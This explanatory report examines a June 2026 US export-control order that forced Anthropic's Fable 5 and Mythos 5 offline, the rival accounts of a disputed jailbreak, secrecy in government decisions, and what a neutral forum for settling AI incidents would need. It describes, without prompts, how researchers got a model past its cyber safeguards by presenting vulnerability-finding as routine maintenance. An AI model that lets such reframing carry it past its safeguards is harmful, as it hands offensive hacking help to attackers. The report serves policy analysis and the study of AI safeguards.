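# Undisclosed government decisions about AI models, and who could settle disputed AI incidents

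## Contested AI incidents and what a neutral forum would need

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, but it published neither the order nor the list of organisations. Officials said they had acted on a dangerous flaw, Anthropic said the flaw was minor, and no body had the standing to settle the dispute.

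The alleged flaw was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Four US agencies recur in disputes of this kind. The Commerce Department administers the export controls that it used against the two models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of Commerce, tests AI models. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, helps run the government's review of new models. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and works on the security of government systems. Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak, took its concern to an official outside these agencies, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Bessent already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

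### What counts as an AI incident

One standard definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The paper calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard" and includes near misses in that category.

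The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI harms, defines incidents differently. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. An event is a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It counts as an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and stops, because the safeguard worked.

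The June jailbreak probably meets neither definition. Nobody reported any harm from it, so it counts as a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The database normally excludes proof-of-concept security demonstrations that nobody has exploited, and Amazon's finding appears to be one.

Even a fixed definition produces inconsistent labels. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor collects news stories and uses language models to classify them. Each article gets its own label, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. The monitor's entry on the June order, *US Government Orders Shutdown of Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), is labelled a "hazard". But the software classified some articles about the same order as background, and one as an incident because the shutdown had disrupted businesses.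 The harm in that article came from the government's order, not from anything the models did.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that reporting laws in the EU, California and New York use even narrower categories. None of those laws requires anyone to publish the reports, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026).

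A definition that leaves out the June jailbreak is of little use for settling disputes about government action, since officials often act before any harm occurs. A wider definition is therefore better for this purpose. It counts as an AI incident any event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, or in which someone showed that it was open to harmful use. This definition covers too many events for any forum to examine them all, since *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls jailbreaks "fundamental to machine learning". Contested incidents, meaning those whose facts, seriousness or cause the parties publicly dispute, are much rarer.

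### What the parties dispute

Some disputes are about what happened. Officials said researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, but security researcher Katie Moussouris told Techzine that no jailbreak had occurred. She says she is the only outside expert to have read the report behind the order.

Other disputes concern how serious the event was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a "narrow" technique that exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, whereas the government thought the technique serious enough to justify an export control.

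The parties may also disagree about what each of them knew or was told. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

These questions should be kept separate because they call for different evidence. Records of the prompts and the model's replies would largely establish what happened, and the parties may have mostly agreed on that in June. Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. It calls this a borderline case because it had deliberately set the safeguards to block some tasks that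 are probably harmless. Whether the result was a jailbreak depends partly on whether getting past that extra margin of caution counts as one.

Seriousness is harder to judge because the industry has no scale for it, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic and CNAS have each proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks. Both lists include how much dangerous capability the jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, and how easily other people can get it. For the fourth criterion, CNAS would score whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also lasts through long autonomous tasks, while Anthropic would score how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. Both lists are sensible, but Anthropic is drafting its version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so the company that reported the June jailbreak and the company that disputed it would both help write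 the scale for judging the next one.

Settling a dispute about who told whom what depends on letters, call notes and testimony from the people involved, since testing the model doesn't help. Axios reported from unnamed sources that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down. An investigator would want to know who set that limit, what they had told the company by then, and how it replied.

### Undisclosed decisions and the reasons for them

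An undisclosed decision is one that takes effect without the government publishing its text or reasons. It can be an order, an exception, a rule or a finding, and secrecy disadvantages different people in each case.

The June 12 letter was an unpublished order. The recipient of such an order can read it, but the public knows about this one only from Anthropic's summary and from a US official who confirmed that Commerce had sent it, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

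An exception is permission for a named party to do what a restriction forbids others. The June 26 approval let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Officials call an organisation cleared this way a trusted partner. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). These exceptions disadvantage the organisations left off the list. Without seeing the list and its criteria, those organisations cannot tell whether they failed a test or whether nobody considered them.

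An unpublished rule is a standard that officials apply repeatedly without making it public. The main example is the framework for reviewing new models. Such rules mostly burden developers, who must design and schedule their products around requirements they may learn only in conversation.

A finding is a factual conclusion, such as the result of a test. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company strengthened them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the original safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the order that CAISI's own department had issued. Anthropic paraphrases CAISI's view in one sentence without giving the reasoning, and has an obvious interest in the result.

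Governments have ordinary, legitimate reasons to withhold such information. One is to protect sources. The administration attributed the June report to a "highly credible trusted partner", though Amazon's name came out within a week. Companies may stop reporting flaws in one another's products if each report exposes them to a public fight. Another reason is to avoid helping attackers, since anyone can copy a working jailbreak prompt. CNAS puts open publication of the prompt at the far end of its scale for how widely a jailbreak has spread. A third reason is commercial confidentiality. A file on a disputed model may describe how its safeguards work, who its customers are, or what the company plans to release next.

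These are good reasons to withhold particular passages, but much weaker reasons to withhold a whole document. The government could withhold the text of a prompt and still publish the legal basis for an order, the date, the severity level it assigned and the criteria for exceptions.

On the other side, publication lets people check whether the government treats similar cases alike. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to CNAS, the jailbreak was universal, meaning it worked across many different requests. No export control followed; the June order was the first use of such powers against an AI model. The difference may be justified, since Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.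 But nobody outside the government can say whether that was why the government acted.

Publication also gives the affected party something to contest. Anthropic said the June 12 letter contained no specific details of the security concern, so the company publicly rebutted what it understood the concern to be. Publication also helps to correct mistakes. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts called for the government to withdraw the order. If Moussouris is right that she was the only outsider who had read the underlying report, nearly all of them were arguing without the main evidence. Their objections may well have been correct, but the government had little reason to be persuaded by them.

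### Five tests for a neutral forum

To settle a disputed AI incident, a neutral forum would have to be independent of the parties, have access to the evidence, be technically competent, and publish a reasoned finding by a deadline. The existing incident collections are useful archives, but they do not settle disputes. Atherton and McGregor state that their database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", and that calling a system "implicated" does not mean anyone has proved a defect. The OECD does not verify the news reports in its monitor.

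Independence matters because the losing side needs a reason to accept the result. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that in every sport "you have to separate the referee from the team players", and concluded that authority should lie with government and never with industry. That works when the dispute is between a company and the public, but in June the government was itself a party to the dispute. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA set up a standing process to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce them and assess the risk. This would probably have given officials a better basis for their decision, which is CNAS's aim, but it could not credibly judge an order from the Commerce Department, because CAISI is part of that department.

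A neutral forum would need the power to demand evidence, since each party will volunteer what helps its own case. According to Sidhu and colleagues, investigators of an AI incident need technical evidence of how users interacted with the system, what actions it took, and what changed in its tasks or permissions. They also need organisational evidence, such as records of who approved a design change, what safeguards the company had documented, and how staff passed a warning upwards. Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Anthropic's policy for Fable was to retain customer data for 30 days, so a forum that began work more than 30 days after an incident might find the relevant conversations deleted unless someone had ordered the company to keep them.

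A neutral forum would need enough technical competence to check the parties' claims itself. Anthropic says it ran the tests from Amazon's report on other models, and that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. This claim is central to the dispute over how serious the incident was, and a forum could check it by obtaining the prompts, running them on the same models and judging whether the outputs are really equivalent. A panel of eminent people who couldn't do this would have to take the company's word or the government's.

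The forum must then publish its finding with reasons. Without them, readers would have a conclusion but no way to weigh it, as with the June 12 letter. Published reasons let outside experts find errors and let the next company predict how the forum will treat its case. This test also conflicts most directly with secrecy, and a forum will often have to explain how dangerous it found an attack method while withholding the method itself.

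One argument for a deadline is that the June order lasted eighteen days. A careful report a year later might be valuable to historians and people designing the next set of rules, but it could not have helped anyone who lost access, or officials deciding whether to restore it. However, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned in comments to Axios that checks required before a model's release come under commercial pressure and could easily be rushed. A forum working while a product was off the market would face the same pressure. The most likely compromise seems to be a short deadline for a provisional finding and a longer one for the full report.

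The tests also conflict with one another. Many of the people competent to judge a jailbreak work for AI companies or government agencies, and much of the evidence in a national security case is open only to people with government clearance. A body can gain competence and access by relying on the parties to a dispute, but doing so makes it less independent of them.

### Causes, liability and review

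Even a body that passed all five tests would still need to know which of three jobs it was doing. Investigating causes means finding out why an event occurred and how to prevent another. In the June case, that would include finding out why Fable's safeguards let the request through. Assigning liability means deciding who broke a duty and who must pay, for example for the losses of customers whose work stopped. Reviewing a government decision means deciding whether officials had the legal power to act, whether they followed a proper procedure and whether their reasons support what they did.

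One body seldom investigates incidents, rules on liability and reviews government decisions, because the methods conflict. People tell an investigator more when their statements won't expose them to a lawsuit. A liability hearing needs opposing sides and strict rules of evidence, which make it slow. Whoever reviews a decision usually looks at what officials knew when they made it, so later discoveries about the model may count for little. The choice of function also affects how reports are collected. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a paper that draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, treats enforcement, the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report as separate design choices, and distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by agencies with no regulatory role.

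The severity of the June jailbreak also doesn't by itself determine whether the order was lawful. An investigator might find that the jailbreak was trivial, while a court might hold that Commerce acted within its powers given the information it had. The order could also have been unlawful even if the jailbreak was dangerous.

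## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the rival accounts of it

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for sharing its strongest hacking-capable models with organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went on general release, with extra safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Both models were unavailable to all users by the night of Friday, June 12.

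Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second quarrel, over who could use an earlier version of Mythos. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it then threatened Anthropic with export controls, while a source close to Anthropic says the company withdrew the access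 without any such threat.

### The warnings and the order

Amazon's researchers tested Fable soon after its release, found a way around its safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent at the Treasury. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two sources familiar with Amazon. It isn't clear whether the tests were Amazon's own idea. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

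Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nobody has publicly named the companies. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* goes further, reporting that the five companies found a workaround in Fable themselves. Five independent discoveries would be much stronger evidence than five calls passing on what Amazon had found.

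Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1pm Eastern, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the models were offline by about 10pm.

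If those times are right, the 90-minute deadline expired nearly three hours before the letter came, so it applied to an earlier request by telephone. The order itself took effect immediately, although some later accounts, such as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with it.

### How a letter about foreign nationals removed the models for everyone

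Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a private notice that one company needs an export licence. Such a letter lets the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), impose the requirement without first writing a public rule. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters usually concern particular customers in China, and public restrictions often follow. Secrecy makes some sense in those cases because an announcement would warn the customer.

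The June letter covered every foreign national. Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

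The order took the models away from Americans too because of a rule about "deemed exports". Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter treated access to the models over the internet as such a release. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before a Canadian in Toronto, a French engineer in California or any of its own foreign employees could use Fable. It couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it gave one access without a licence. With a few weeks' notice, it might have built a nationality check or kept the models running for organisations it had already vetted.

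It is doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. It also cites a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to a model with the release of object code (the machine-readable form of a program), which the deemed-export rule expressly excludes.

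The effect on Americans seems to have been intended. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, a US official says that Lutnick, at President Trump's direction, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell him the letter was coming. According to the official, Amodei called back that night after realising the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, officials wanted a recall and used export law because it was available. Trump's June 2 executive order on AI had set up voluntary testing before release but gave officials no way to stop a release.

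Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. For the four days before that, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's summary, officials' remarks and press reports from people who had seen a copy. Those reports could mislead. News Times (2026), carrying an earlier Bloomberg story, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that he had acted because officials feared such diversion. Both descriptions fit the letter, in which Lutnick named the kind of risk the regulation requires but gave no facts to show it existed.

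### The talks and the restoration

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The US official who described Lutnick's calls told Axios that the company arrived wanting to prove it had already resolved everything, but that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more.

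Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

On June 26 Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported a day later that the Pentagon and the NSA had still not approved Fable's return, although other agencies considered it safe. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1.

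### The government's case

The government's case has to come from the letter, a long post by David Sacks, and officials who mostly spoke without giving their names.

The officials' argument starts from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public because of their hacking ability. Fable is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who got fully past them would have Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* summarises a post in which Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Another official complained to Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway. Anthropic had said at the launch that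 it expected people to find some jailbreaks.

An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. On that view, delaying the order could do harm, because attackers might break into those systems in the meantime and switching Fable off later would not undo the damage. Officials also said that other companies' models did not need the same treatment because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

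Officials describe the order as a last resort. They told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, and that Bessent had warned Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. Sources told Fox Business the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order. A senior official called the company's response to the problem "recklessness". Mayer Brown is sceptical of the legal theory but thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis.

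This is a reasonable argument for acting fast on incomplete evidence, if the bypass really gave access to Mythos's capabilities. A jailbreak of Fable is a reason to withdraw Fable, but it is not an obvious reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and whose approved users didn't need a jailbreak. Concern about who was on Anthropic's list of partners would better explain the order against Mythos 5. Officials also gave different conditions for ending the order. Sacks said he wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, which the company could at least attempt, but it could do little to meet another condition, the security of government networks.

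### The technical evidence

Amazon has not published its report and says it does not discuss such conversations with governments. Most of what the public knows about the report's contents comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to read it. By her account, Fable refused a direct request to look for security flaws but did closely related work when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. They tested it on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs took manual work.

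In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris concludes that this was routine defensive work, not a bypass. She is well qualified to judge, since she co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her and showed her the report privately, and Axios reported that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". That view of her has no bearing on her technical argument, but it means her review was unlikely to persuade the officials who had to decide.

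Her conclusion also conflates whether the researchers got past Anthropic's safeguards with whether those safeguards should have blocked the work. The researchers did get past safeguards that Anthropic had set to refuse this kind of work. Moussouris's stronger point is that the safeguards should not have blocked it, because defenders need it every day. Kahn (2026) noted in Fortune that attackers could use it as well, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Moussouris also wrote that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier suggests that she was wrong that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, but right that a fix would weaken the model for defenders.

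Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. It says that all of them could match Fable's one demonstration of an attack, and that weaker models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The company published these conclusions without the prompts or outputs. Even if the conclusions are right, a test that every model passes cannot measure how much the models differ. It shows that Amazon's examples were easy, but not what the same technique could have drawn out of Fable on a hard target.

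The main technical dispute is whether the technique exposed abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic says it did not. Fox Business, reporting the concerns of administration officials, wrote that it opened Mythos's full cyber abilities. To settle this, someone would have to apply the technique to problems that otherwise only Mythos can solve and see whether Fable solves them. Neither side has published such a test.

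Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the group of experts that sent an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on June 14, SC Media reported. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that security staff already used other models, some of them open-source, for the same work. People who work with several models every day could make that argument without Amazon's report, but they needed the report to say whether Amazon's researchers had gone further than ordinary use. Stamos later said that he had reviewed the research, as Moussouris had, and agreed with Anthropic, according to TechSpot.

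The NSA is on the other side, but it has published no technical finding. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. It later judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, according to the US official, and was among the last to approve Fable's return. The agency knows a great deal about hacking, so its opposition deserves some weight. But if it already wanted controls before June 9, its original reason cannot have been the flaw Amazon found afterwards. It was probably worried about the model in general, or about who had access to it.

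### What the government had tested

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that no interagency review of the order had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Other parts of the government knew about the order, since Bessent and the White House had taken part in the calls, but Kessler's point was that nobody outside Commerce had to approve it.

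He also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members of Congress pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

If Kessler meant an evaluation of Amazon's technique, officials had about a day to carry it out between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. The US official who spoke to Axios said that the government ran its own tests, but did not say whether it ran them before the order. If Kessler meant earlier tests of the model, his answer seems at odds with The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), in which people close to the matter say that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch.

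CAISI's results would resolve this, but officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal story from the week of Fable's release, in which unnamed sources said that officials, including Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the executive order. A White House spokeswoman replied in general terms that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, but did not deny the story. In a letter to Lutnick on August 13, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked about CAISI's "recent cessation of publishing information" on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The letter supports the claim that some publication stopped, but it concerns a different kind of report and is weaker evidence of who gave the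 instruction. The story is probably true, but no official has confirmed it on the record.

### Where the accounts conflict

The last column of the table marks whether publishing Lutnick's letter and Amazon's report would settle each dispute.

| Dispute | Officials' version | Anthropic's version | Would the two documents settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the government cleared the release? | An official told Axios that Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order and knew that a jailbreak could happen. | Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval. People close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies within Commerce had approved the launch. | No. It would take the correspondence from before June 9. |
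| What did officials ask for on June 12, and how long did the company have? | An official told Axios that they spent hours asking the company to withdraw the model. | A company source told Axios of a call at 1pm, a 90-minute limit and no details. | Only the time and terms of the formal order. The calls came first. |
| Did Amodei refuse a fix? | Sacks, in the post that Tom's Hardware reported, says that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. | A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything. | No. It would take notes of the calls, or testimony. |
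| Was the finding a jailbreak? | Fox Business, reporting officials' concerns, describes a bypass that opened the full abilities of Mythos. | Anthropic calls it a borderline case that exposed no such abilities. Moussouris, for Luta Security, says that it was no bypass. | Mostly. Amazon's report would show what the researchers obtained, though not what else the technique could do. |
| Had a China-linked group gained access? | A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials suspected so. | A spokesperson said that the White House did not raise this when discussing the jailbreak, and that Anthropic prohibits use from within China, as Nolan reports. | No. It would take access logs and intelligence. |
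| What did CAISI think of the safeguards? | A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found the first changes inadequate. | Anthropic says that CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". | No. It would take CAISI's test results. |

Several of these pairs do not contradict each other. Sacks says the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Security experts told The Irish Times that a fix would take weeks, so withdrawal was the only part of the request that Anthropic could have met on June 12, and it did not withdraw the models until the letter forced it to. If Anthropic offered to work on a fix while keeping Fable running, it could truthfully deny refusing to fix the flaw, and Sacks could still call its response a refusal.

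The accounts of CAISI's view may describe different moments or different questions. A tester can think a set of safeguards unusually strong overall and still want one gap closed. Anthropic's statement about China covers what the White House said in certain conversations, so it does not deny that anyone in China reached Mythos. The original claim also has little support, since it came from one unnamed person and, according to Nolan's summary, it was unclear what evidence the government had.

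The dispute about clearance may depend on what "approval" means. The executive order was voluntary and created no procedure for granting or refusing permission, so there may be no record of a decision either way. Some sources on Anthropic's side describe explicit approval, while others say the government received several notices of the release and did not object. If CAISI was satisfied while the NSA was arguing for controls, Anthropic could honestly report approval from one part of the government while officials elsewhere remembered only their own objections.

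### How secrecy produces conflicting accounts

No single party has the whole record. Amazon has its report and the data behind it. Anthropic has users' conversations with the models, its own comparison tests and notes of its side of the calls. CAISI and the NSA have their test results, and the government has whatever led it to suspect a China-linked group. Even if everyone were honest, people who had seen different parts of this record would give different accounts.

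The parties also choose what to release. Anthropic published the favourable conclusions of its comparison and CAISI's praise for its safeguards, and it gave Amazon's report to a reviewer of its choice. Officials described the parts of the calls where the company seemed dismissive, but released no tests showing what the bypass could do. Both had a lot at stake, since Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and the government was defending a use of export law that many lawyers doubted. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had reason to say as little as possible.

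Much of the rest came from people who would not give their names. A reader cannot tell whether "an official" in one story is the same person as in another, or whether that person was on the call. An anonymous speaker who turns out to be wrong faces few consequences. Reporters can report the rival versions together, as Nolan and Fox Business did, but they can't rule one out without the records. The accounts also differ on whether officials could reach Amodei. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable. A source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Telephone records would probably settle whether they were in touch that quickly, but neither side has released any.

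A false claim from the same weeks, that Mythos had broken into the NSA's classified systems, was corrected after it spread online. It came from a remark by Senator Mark Warner, which Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, had quoted. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that Joshi explained on June 21 that the quotation was accurate but had lost crucial context as it spread. The correction was possible because the speaker was named and others could check what he had said.

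The leak of Lutnick's letter meant that lawyers could test the order against the powers it cited. Before the leak, the Just Security article had to infer the legal basis, and discussed Commerce's power to send private letters about weapons of mass destruction. The letter instead relied on the rule about military intelligence. The leak did little to resolve the factual disputes, because the letter contained almost no facts. Two days after Bloomberg published it, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what factual basis he had for the finding of risk, who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether other models had the same capability, when officials first raised their concerns with the company, and whether officials had asked it to pause before issuing the order.

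Publishing Amazon's report would do more, because outside researchers could repeat the work on Fable and on weaker models, and extend it to harder targets. An edited version would probably carry little risk, though the usual objection is that publication would give attackers a method. Moussouris has already described the technique in public, and Anthropic says it now blocks nearly every attempt.

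An investigator with the power to demand records from Anthropic and the government could probably settle most of the disputes about approval, the calls and CAISI's opinion within weeks. The suspicion about China would be harder to settle, because Anthropic's logs might show which accounts had used Mythos but probably not whom their users worked for. Any evidence on that is likely to be in intelligence files that the government has the best reasons to keep secret.

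## Unpublished exceptions and the unpublished review framework

In his second letter to Anthropic, dated June 26, 2026, Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed an export licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an attachment, Annex A. The letter restored access for those organisations only. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which quotes parts of the letter, put their number at more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He did not mention Fable 5, which stayed under the June 12 order until the end of the month. The Commerce Department published neither the letter nor the annex.

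The exception also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic, so access now depended on a person's employer instead of their nationality. Since Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone, the annex became the list of who could use it.

Very little is public about how officials chose the organisations. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use the model. Anthropic, in an announcement quoted by Mayer Brown, described the recipients as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Neither statement gives criteria that an organisation could use to check whether it qualifies. It isn't clear whether Lutnick meant Anthropic's safeguards or the partners', whether organisations had to apply, or whether officials removed any. Outsiders also can't compare the annex with the administration's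 earlier list of 111 organisations for the previous version of Mythos.

Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its models. He may have meant only that the talks would continue. But if Anthropic made this commitment in exchange for the exception, its competitors and customers have good reason to want to know the terms.

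### OpenAI's partner list and the position of allies

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners because the government had asked it to. The request was not based on an export control. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI described "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" and called the limit a short-term step. Semafor called the same partners "government-approved", but a company can share names with the government without the government approving them. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit's lawsuit over these records, alleges a private agreement to restrict the model to partners the government had vetted. The nonprofit alleges this "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove.

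The limit lasted less than two weeks, ending when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on July 9. In some ways it is still harder to examine than the Anthropic order, for which Lutnick had to cite legal powers that lawyers could test once the June 12 letter leaked. An informal request needs no legal basis, and a company that agrees to one has no order to challenge. OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, so it may not have felt free to refuse, though nobody has reported a threat.

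In July, Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that a new programme called GOLD EAGLE would decide which partners got access to new models. The White House had launched the programme on July 14 as a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate on finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases and said that testing was voluntary, according to Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. Officials could truthfully deny approving releases and still approve which customers get a model first.

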